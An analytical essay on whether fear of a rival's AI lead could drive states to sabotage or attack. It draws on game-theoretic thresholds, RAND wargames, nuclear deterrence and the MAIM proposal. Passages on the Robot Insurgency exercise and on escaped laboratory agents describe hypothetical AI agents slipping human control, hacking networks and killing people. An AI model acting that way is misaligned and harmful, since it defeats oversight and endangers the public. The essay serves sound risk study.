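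AI could also make the crisis harder to manage. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Third parties could spread convincing forgeries while leaders tried to make sense of huge amounts of machine-generated data. A weaker state that was losing ground might hand some nuclear launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

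### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both want peace can frighten each other into fighting. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

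A game between two states shows how strong the fear must be before a state acts on it. Each state either waits or strikes, and the table gives one state's results.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This state waits** | 0 | −40 |
| **This state strikes** | −20 | −30 |

If a state is sure that its rival will wait, it should wait too, and lose nothing instead of 20. If it is sure that its rival will strike, it should also strike, and lose 30 instead of 40. Striking is the better choice only if the rival's chance of striking is above two thirds, the point at which both choices lose 26.7 on average.

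Peace is fairly safe when the threshold is that high. Now suppose the rival, if left alone, might also win an AI lead that would leave this state 40 worse off, and that a strike would prevent it.

| Chance that the rival is about to win the lead | Strike if the rival's chance of striking is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 30% | 44% |
| 45% | 17% |
| 50% | 0% |

If the chance of a decisive lead is above 50%, the state should strike even if it is certain that its rival will wait, as in the earlier example of a purely preventive attack. Below 50%, fear of a decisive lead and fear of being struck first can together justify an attack. At 45%, for example, the state has no good reason to attack a rival it trusts completely, but a one-in-five risk of being struck first is enough to give it one.

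The leading state may then have a reason to attack as well. Suppose China is ahead and would prefer peace, but believes that American officials put the chance of a decisive Chinese lead at 60%. It should expect an American strike, so it would lose 40 by waiting and 30 by striking first. This could happen even if the Chinese project were far from an intelligence explosion, because the danger comes from what American officials believe about the project and what Chinese officials think they believe.

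Fear can also build up in steps, because neither government knows how nervous the other's leaders are. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's leaders would strike regardless, a 20% chance that they would strike if they saw at least a 10% risk of being struck, and a 20% chance that they would strike at a risk of 30%. In the remaining 50% of cases, the leaders are calm and follow the first table, striking only if the risk is above 67%. The 10% risk from leaders who would strike regardless is enough to make the most nervous ones strike, which raises the risk to 30%. The next group then strikes too, which raises the risk to 50%, where it stops. But if each side hears a rumour that the other has a 30% chance of a decisive lead, the calm leaders' threshold falls to 44%, so they also strike and war is certain.

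All of these thresholds assume that a strike would certainly stop the rival's project. If it would work only half the time, a 45% chance of a lead would lower the threshold to 52%, not to 17%. A project that has already spread to many sites is therefore a less tempting target. The most dangerous time is while the project is still being copied to other sites, because the attacker can see that a strike will soon be less likely to work.

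### Rushing instead of attacking

A frightened government could also speed up its own AI research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear first strike with a race to deploy AGI before a rival does. In its model, a first strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Here *I* is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be fired, and *D* is the damage from retaliation.

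With *I* at 10, *D* at 1,000 and a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 122. That threshold rises to 233 if retaliation would do twice as much damage, or to 1,020 if the chance of success is 50% instead. Fear of retaliation therefore deters a nuclear attacker. In the model's AGI race, by contrast, the expected damage from a disaster does not affect when a state deploys, because a state cannot make the disaster less likely by waiting.

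The last assumption may not hold, since a state that slowed down might persuade its rival to do the same. But the comparison helps explain why a government might rush its own project rather than attack a rival's data centres. A rival with nuclear weapons might retaliate for a bombing raid, but it is unlikely to do so for a faster training run. Rushing would still alarm the rival, and could leave each side less time to check what the other was doing.

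*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US-China race as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The last game adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals. These dangers could give them a reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of AGI.

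In the two-state example above, a state that trusts its rival wants to wait, so reassurance can keep the peace. Trust does not help in Root's first game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by defecting even if it expects its rival to cooperate. The United States and China could be in either situation, depending on what they would gain from sabotage and what they would suffer in return, and anyone modelling the crisis has to assume those values.

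Root's finding about repeated play also contrasts with the RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that repetition can make cooperation easier if states can detect when a rival is rushing and punish it. If research is well hidden, states may be unable to do that, and Root's gloomier result becomes more plausible.

### What players did in simulated crises

RAND, an American research organisation, has also studied such crises through role-playing exercises. It ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, according to RAND's Rich Girven. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, usually playing senior American officials who advise the president. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future,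 then receive news that usually makes it worse.

The Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, is the closest to a crisis over hidden progress (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company said that it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the government for support.

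Participants had to judge whether the technical claims in China's timetable and the American company's announcement were true. Many wanted to speed up American research through more investment and looser energy regulations. They also discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These choices show a preference for racing over attacking, though the first turn gave participants no reason to think that China was already ahead.

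The response participants favoured depended largely on what they believed about AGI. Those who expected the first country to develop it to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had received the same intelligence report, so a better report on the Chinese programme might not have resolved their disagreement.

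RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times to test how participants would respond when they did not know who had attacked them. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the United States more widely. Participants said that if China was responsible, it had committed an act of war, and the United States should pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to work quickly with China to secure computer networks. They thought doing both would be very hard.

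In the second turn, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had blamed China and acted on that belief would have been preparing to fight the country whose help it now needed. Participants also said they would respond more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. A real government might face the same choice if agents escaped from a laboratory and began breaking into foreign networks, since the victims could easily mistake the accident for an attack by the laboratory's government.

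In another simulation, a board game about the AI race, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Usually four teams play governments and other leading actors, so a team that attacks faces opponents who can respond. The game's developers said their concern about such attacks had grown over time. But players lose very little by starting a war in a game, so this is better evidence that people find the idea of attacking natural than that real leaders would attack.

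### Who plays China?

In Two Moonshots, all the participants advised the American president, and China's actions were scripted. Such an exercise can show how Americans react to news about a Chinese project, but it can't show how each side's fear increases the other's, because no one plays the Chinese side. If participants had put American bombers on alert, no Chinese team would have had to decide whether an attack was coming.

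The mix of participants also limits what the exercises can show. About two thirds of the fifty or so people in the Robot Insurgency sessions were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and in one session nine of the twelve were junior analysts. The rest were current or former American officials, some of them very senior. They know how Washington makes decisions, but their guesses about Beijing could all be wrong in the same way. Participants in an exercise about AGI also have to take it seriously for two hours, whereas a real president might dismiss the first report. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. The results are more useful for preparedness, since they show which questions officials would need to answer quickly but not how likely an attack would be.

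One way to add an opponent is to have an AI system play China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government and an AI agent played China's. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and unlike a script, it could react to what the Americans did. But records of past hacking are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they expected an attack on their country's most important laboratory.

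Matlin (2026), in *Position*, gives more general reasons for caution about wargames that use language models. In an open-ended game, a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so the model's own tendencies could escalate a crisis. Matlin also warns of a failure of strategic imagination. He argues that such games should for now be used to test AI systems, and should not inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case that this is safe. Chinese officials and scholars playing their own side would be a better test, though they might have reasons to hide how they would really behave.

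### What lengthens decision time

Doubt about the intelligence explosion gives leaders a reason to wait. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the intercepted message is accurate and a 50% chance that the loop it describes would lead to a decisive advantage. The chance of a decisive advantage is then 30%, which puts the threshold for striking in the two-state example at 44%. An official who was sure the loop would lead to a decisive advantage would use 60% instead, and would strike even a rival that was certain to wait. This doubt is reasonable on present evidence, but it would weaken if models visibly began to improve much faster.

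Waiting is also less dangerous than it may seem in a crisis. If the rival's research is running at 1.9 times the old pace, a month spent looking for a second source adds less than a month to the gap. A month's delay would be disastrous only if research had already become far faster than that, or if the rival was about to put its project out of reach.

The rival also needs time to turn its better AI into usable weapons, and the other side can use some of that time to check the report and prepare its defences. Cyberweapons are an exception to this delay, so a government that feared a cyberattack might feel it had to act immediately, even if it expected to have years before facing any new missile.

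Better defences would make waiting safer. In the example, a 45% chance of a lead that causes a loss of 40 lowers the threshold to 17%. If backup systems and well-protected networks reduced that loss to 25, the threshold would be 47%. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparations of this kind so that the United States can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) similarly proposes restraint, assurance and resilience on both sides as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A state can build resilience without trusting anyone, while threatening sabotage gives its rival another reason to expect an attack.

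The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees that more time would help. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the danger comes largely from the long ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that faster development could therefore make relations more stable. A shorter period would give leaders fewer occasions to misjudge a rival, but also less time to correct any one mistake. In the example of the intercepted message, the shortage of time made attack look better than waiting. Her argument also depends on both sides recognising AGI when it arrives, which is doubtful if even its developers disagree about what counts as AGI.

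Governments can save time by settling some questions before a crisis. Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance and channels for coordinating their governments' response. If officials have already decided what evidence would justify a military alert, they will not have to argue about it while the rival is moving its equipment.

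Communication between rivals can help too. During the Cuban missile crisis, an important letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, Washington used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were only going to investigate. A text from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites Cold War hotlines as a model for modest cooperation on AI.

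The new US-China channel on AI could serve a similar purpose. Beijing could use it to say that the air defences around a data centre were part of a planned exercise, or Washington could warn that escaped AI agents, not its military, were attacking Chinese networks. A call could not settle whether a laboratory had begun an intelligence explosion, because its government would deny it either way and might not know. But the caller could offer to keep the model at its present sites during talks. If the other side could check this, an attack that would work today would still work next month, so neither government would have to decide that night.

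## How likely is a preventive attack?

No state is known to have attacked another's AI projects to stop it from pulling ahead, so nobody can calculate the odds from past experience. Estimates depend on what leaders stand to gain and lose, and on what counts as an attack. A government unwilling to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres might still try to corrupt their software.

### Sabotage, strikes and war

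Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, uses "preventive attack" loosely in his chapter for Perry World House to include cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and missile strikes. The targets could be laboratories, chip factories, power stations, AI models or the people who work on them. These attacks differ in how much they destroy and in how easily the victim can tell who is responsible, and both affect the chance of retaliation.

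Past attacks on nuclear programmes had different consequences. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a Syrian reactor, and Syria did not strike back. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. No government admitted responsibility, and no war followed. But when Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the two countries fought for twelve days, and the United States later joined in the bombing.

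Unlike Iran and Syria, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so the most likely form of attack between them is covert sabotage, though it might not stop a project. Expecting sabotage is consistent with thinking that war is very unlikely.

### The case for a high risk

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence make this claim. Superintelligence could give such an advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, because otherwise rivals would keep up, and only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence.

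A state that expected its rival to gain this advantage would see the rival's project as a threat to its survival. It would have to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards its own nuclear weapons would no longer protect it.

An all-out nuclear war would be about as bad for the attacker as losing the race, so Katzke and Futerman consider a limited attack. A rival might use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against American data centres and chip factories, hoping the United States would not respond with its full arsenal. They suggest non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, since the attacker would expect a milder response.

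In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close the project was, or expected to win. They find none of these reassuring. Rivals who did not understand superintelligence would not be racing to build it, so the United States would have no reason to race either. Secrecy would probably fail because such a large project would use conspicuous amounts of power, equipment and staff. And a rival that expected to win would have to be so close in the race that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

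If rivals can steal the research, they can keep up, and the United States gains little by racing. Security strict enough to stop them gives them more reason to attack. It could also concentrate the project in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy.

The argument about secrecy is weaker when progress comes from software, because such progress leaves few outward signs. The list of exceptions also omits some reasons for restraint. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. In that case, they would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

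### The case for a low risk

Burdette and Demelash also consider whether an attack would work and what losses it would bring. Clark (2025) quotes their framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*, and the table applies them to an AI race.

| What leaders must judge | Attack looks better if | Attack looks worse if |
|---|---|---|
| How power will shift | AI will soon bring a large and lasting advantage | AI spreads slowly, leaving time to catch up |
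| Whether an attack would work | The project depends on a few data centres | The project uses many well-protected sites |
| What an attack would cost | Fighting would stay limited | Fighting could grow into a general war |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | The rival seems bound to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Both sides could live with the new balance |

The second variable is the easiest for a government to change. It can spread its AI work over more sites and protect them better, which Clark reports that the RAND study recommends. It would do best to start well before a crisis, when a rival would be less likely to think the move leaves it one last chance to attack.

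Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

A state that already had AGI may be more likely to attack than a state that was behind, even though the state behind has more to fear. The state behind would have to attack before anyone knew what AGI could do, and its target would be at least as strong as before. A state with AGI would know much more about AGI's value, and might have new weapons that reduced its losses in an attack and made the attack more likely to work.

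The earlier examples show how much this matters. A state should never attack if it fears a loss of 40, would lose 20 by attacking and has a 50% chance of success. A state with AGI that fears the same loss, but would lose only 10 by attacking and has an 80% chance of success, should attack if it is at least 31% sure that its fear is justified. A state that builds a secret lead might therefore be more dangerous to its rival than its rival is to it.

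But a monopoly does not always lead to an attack. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet project, although some Americans wanted a preventive war. It expected the monopoly to last longer, and it could not have been sure of a quick victory over the Soviet army in Europe. An AI monopoly might seem more urgent to protect if its holder thought a rival was only months behind.

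The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches nearly the same conclusion. Both versions conclude that the probability of war is low. But the working paper compares the chances of preventive "war" to keep a monopoly and to prevent one, while the later version compares the chances of preventive "attacks". The new wording leaves open the possibility that sabotage or a single air raid is much more likely than war.

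In the later version, Burdette and Demelash also find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military power and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first. Katzke and Futerman assume similar beliefs, so the two pairs of researchers agree about which beliefs are dangerous. But Burdette and Demelash give more weight to the downsides of attacking that might deter a frightened government.

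### When no amount of suspicion is enough

Better evidence about a rival's project can't make an attack worthwhile if the attack would do the state far more harm than the loss it was meant to prevent. Suppose losing the AI race would harm a state by 40 units, and a limited attack would harm it by 5 but might lead to a nuclear war that would add another 1,000. At a 5% risk of nuclear war, the expected harm from attacking is 55 units. Since the attack could prevent a loss of 40 at most, the state should hold back even if it is certain that its rival is about to win.

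The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that would be worth running. In the last column, losing the race would be as bad as nuclear war.

| Chance that the rival is about to win | Chance that the attack works | If losing the race costs 40 | If losing the race costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.5% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 50% | Never worth attacking | 4.5% |

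Katzke and Futerman in effect describe the last column, where a state might reasonably run a large risk of nuclear war on fairly weak evidence. The column with a loss of 40 is closer to a future in which the loser has a weaker economy and less influence but stays independent. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends heavily on how much leaders think the loser would lose, which depends on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it.

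### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Second-strike forces are the nuclear weapons, such as missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, that a state could use to retaliate after a surprise attack. Deterrence would fail if AI helped a rival destroy them all at once or shoot down any missiles that survived.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

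Pruet and colleagues also describe one way this could happen. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are very good at detecting such disturbances. Superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would make these sensors more practical at sea, and AI shows some promise in the search for such materials. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough, however, and they offer the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

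They also argue that a state that is behind has a much stronger reason to attack if AI quickly brings a decisive advantage than if its benefits arrive gradually. In the gradual case, the state gains little by attacking and has time to find a response.

Fearon thinks second-strike forces would survive in either case. In his chapter for Perry World House, he points out that an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of things could go wrong with such an attack, and no one could rehearse it under real conditions. Even a superintelligence would therefore have trouble estimating the attack's chance of success.

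An attacker's chance of destroying every target falls quickly as the number of targets grows. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 90% chance of destroying them all. Adding a hundred mobile launchers, each also with a 99% chance of being destroyed, would lower the chance of destroying everything to about 33%. In practice the chances might not be independent. A sensor that could find one submarine could probably find the others too, but a single hidden flaw in that sensor could also leave the whole fleet intact.

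The defender could make the task harder still by building decoys, moving its weapons at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon repeats a suggestion that missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel among many decoys, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities instead.

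Some of these countermeasures would be dangerous, since a bomb hidden in a foreign city might go off by accident or be stolen. Countermeasures also take time to put in place, and a state would not know it needed them if its rival had made the breakthrough in secret. But the rival would also need time to build the new sensors and spread them across the oceans, and this work would be much harder to hide than the research behind them.

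Rendall and colleagues are less willing than Fearon to set limits on what a superintelligence could do. They compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of argument, noting that if we may imagine any ability at all, the only sensible policy is to destroy all such research immediately. He looks instead for limits that would bind any intelligence. For example, it could not predict which target a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. Fearon's approach is more useful for planning, though it cannot rule out a method that nobody has thought of.

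If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons discourage a preventive attack by making it more dangerous and by making it less disastrous to lose the AI race. Even a much richer and better-armed rival could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an American invasion extremely risky.

Even if Fearon is wrong, the state that is behind would still face an opponent with working nuclear weapons. Fear of losing its own deterrent would give it a stronger motive to attack but would not protect it from retaliation. A leading state that could destroy its rival's weapons would have much less retaliation to fear. This is another reason to take seriously Burdette and Demelash's finding that the holder of a monopoly is the more likely attacker.

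False beliefs could still cause a disaster. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other is about to fire.

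### Disbelief as a brake

Rendall and colleagues expect officials not to believe in superintelligence. This disbelief makes preventive war less likely, but it may also lead officials to ignore the danger of losing control of AI.

A visible intelligence explosion could remove this restraint. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, but only a 10% chance that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Together these give a 6% chance of a decisive advantage. If losing the race counts as a loss of 40, waiting means an average loss of 2.4, which is less than the loss of 5 from even a well-contained attack. If the official then saw the rival's models improve dramatically every few weeks and raised the 10% estimate to 80%, the average loss from waiting would rise to 19.2. An attack that was certain to work would then look worthwhile if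 the risk of nuclear war was below about 1.4%.

That is still a small risk, but real leaders might accept a larger one. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. Kennedy put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war at between one in three and even, his adviser Theodore Sorensen later recalled. The missiles in Cuba did not threaten to end American independence, so Kennedy was accepting far more risk than the column with a loss of 40 allows. But he chose the blockade over an air strike, and a leader worried about AI could also look for something less dangerous than an attack.

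Neither the American nor the Chinese government has so far shown much sign of believing that its survival depends on winning an AI race. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has also let China buy powerful Nvidia chips, which Rendall and colleagues take as evidence that the United States is not consistently racing. They also see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it might start if Americans keep describing the situation as a race.

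This leaves AI experts with a choice that Clark describes as a trap. They could tell leaders how powerful AI may become, which would help those leaders prepare but might also make an attack more tempting. Or they could say little and hope that AI turns out to be stabilising. Keeping quiet would become less effective as the models improved, since leaders would eventually see the progress for themselves. They might then reach the most alarming conclusion during a crisis, with no time to consider the reasons for doubt.

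### Taiwan

AI fears are more likely to contribute to a war over Taiwan than to start a war by themselves. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States arms it and might defend it. Both governments have planned for such a war for decades, and they could fight one even if neither believed in superintelligence.

Taiwan's chip factories give each side another reason to care who controls the island. If China blockaded Taiwan, American AI companies would soon lose most of their supply of new advanced chips. China would lose chips too, but fewer, because American export controls already limit its supply. A blockade would do little to stop an intelligence explosion already under way, because American laboratories could continue their research on the chips they had. It could matter much more in a race lasting several years.

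AI could also affect when a war began. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, because invaders have to expose themselves when they cross open ground or water. But a state with a temporary lead might want to use it before the other side caught up. Or Chinese leaders who saw the United States pulling ahead might decide that they would soon lose their last chance to take Taiwan. In the framework Burdette and Demelash use, both the shift in power and the belief that conflict was coming anyway would then favour an attack.

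Once a war had begun, AI projects would become much more tempting targets. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to make concessions, even if the war had nothing to do with AI. In the simplest earlier example, where attacking meant a loss of 20, the threshold for attacking was a 50% chance that the rival was sprinting. If the state was already at war and bombing a data centre meant a further loss of only 5, the threshold would fall to 12.5%.

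Each side could also misread the other's aims. China might blockade Taiwan to force its government into political talks, and officials in Washington might mistake this for an attempt to cripple American AI. If the United States responded by moving bombers closer to China, Chinese officials might conclude that their data centres were the target.

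## Can threats of sabotage deter a secret project?

Threats of attack might make an AI race safer if every government expected a bid for dominance to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this kind of deterrence in March 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would have little reason to race for a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. But rivals can only sabotage a project they know about.

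### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate other states, and that if it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. Other states would want to stop the project in either case, and they probably could. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier research relies on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

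The risk of losing control of an AI system gives even friendly states a reason to object to its development. Rendall and colleagues list it as one of the three main dangers of an AI race, along with falling behind a rival and starting a war. A British government that trusted Washington completely might still fear an American system that nobody controlled.

The threats form an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government would start low, giving its rival a chance to stop, and escalate only if the project continued. The activity most likely to trigger the threats is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that people do now.

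Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep these threats from starting a war. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to one another and discuss which projects they could not accept. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them against sabotage. They would also allow some form of inspection, so that a rival did not destroy a data centre that was only running AI services for customers.

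The proposal claims first that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, so something like MAIM will exist whether or not anyone wants it. It also claims that governments should strengthen this deterrent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney examine only the first claim, and doubt it. But even if the first claim is true, the second does not follow, because governments might do better to protect their data centres than to leave them exposed.

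### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching a nuclear attack | Racing for a monopoly on superintelligence |
| Threat | Destroying the attacker's country | Sabotaging the project, with worse to follow |
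| When a state carries out the threat | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
| What the state must observe | Missiles or explosions | Research inside a rival's laboratory |

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM makes the threat of striking first permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ. They call MAIM pre-emption, though strictly it is prevention, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because years of sabotage did not end that programme or prevent the bombing of June 2025.

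Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make MAD work: a clear red line, an attack that everyone can see coming, a known attacker, weapons that survive a first strike, near certainty that retaliation will succeed, weapons that don't launch themselves, and a shared understanding of all this. They find that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because sabotage is not retaliation and doesn't require weapons that survive an attack or a known attacker. They are right that the attacker needn't be known, since a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who was responsible. But sabotage makes detection harder, because a state must notice that someone else's research is going unusually well in order to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence, whereas to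 retaliate it needs to notice only that it has been attacked.

### Can rivals see the project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM requires too much of intelligence agencies. They would watch chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Progress may also come in bursts too short for a rival to detect and respond to. The agencies would also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites.

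China can probably find a secret American project more easily than the United States can find a Chinese one. American laboratories have poor security, while China's government watches its citizens closely enough to make foreign spying difficult. Chinese companies release many of their models, though, which helps American analysts. If Arnold is right about this imbalance, Chinese sabotage would hit the right target more often than American sabotage, and the United States would be more likely than China to attack a harmless project.

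Spying can itself cause a confrontation. An agent who copies a laboratory's research plans to judge its progress has also stolen them, and the laboratory's government cannot tell whether the purpose was monitoring or theft. Even spying that both sides tolerate can go wrong. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 aircraft collecting traces of Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

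Arnold describes two mistakes that poor intelligence could cause. In a false positive, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China may retaliate. In a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first. A government that believed it could never recover from a false negative might prefer to risk a false positive.

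Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM, because rivals would spy on and misjudge each other even without a doctrine of deterrence. They also note that in most projections an intelligence explosion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. At the measured pace of research, a fifteen-month lead would take more than a year to build, which supports their point.

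The claim that MAIM adds nothing to the danger is harder to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more tolerant of sabotage, making it easier for governments to justify. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also lower the attacker's losses. In the earlier example of a watcher that saw nothing, lower losses led to more mistaken attacks.

### Where is the red line?

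David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests the proposal against established deterrence theory in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Abecassis sets seven conditions for deterrence. The other side must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and it must have both the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must exceed the gain from crossing the line, and the other side must care about gains and losses.

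He thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem. Automation advances in small steps, and a state can take each one without giving its rival a good moment to object. Strategists call this "salami slicing". A foreign government that objected only to full automation would have had no reason to act in August 2026, when Anthropic's AI completed 26% of research and development with only high-level supervision. By 95%, that government might find it too late to act.

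A laboratory can also approach the threshold for sabotage without meaning to. Training a model to be better at programming in general will probably make it better at AI research too. Developers often can't predict how good a new model will be at a particular task, and they can make it much more capable after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the laboratory.

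Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to solve the monitoring problem by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line if it needs the inspections to find out whether the project has crossed it. The government could use some other threat to make the rival open its laboratories, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail, and the government would have good reason to distrust whatever it saw.

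Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws often forbid "unreasonable" conduct without defining it. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*: Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

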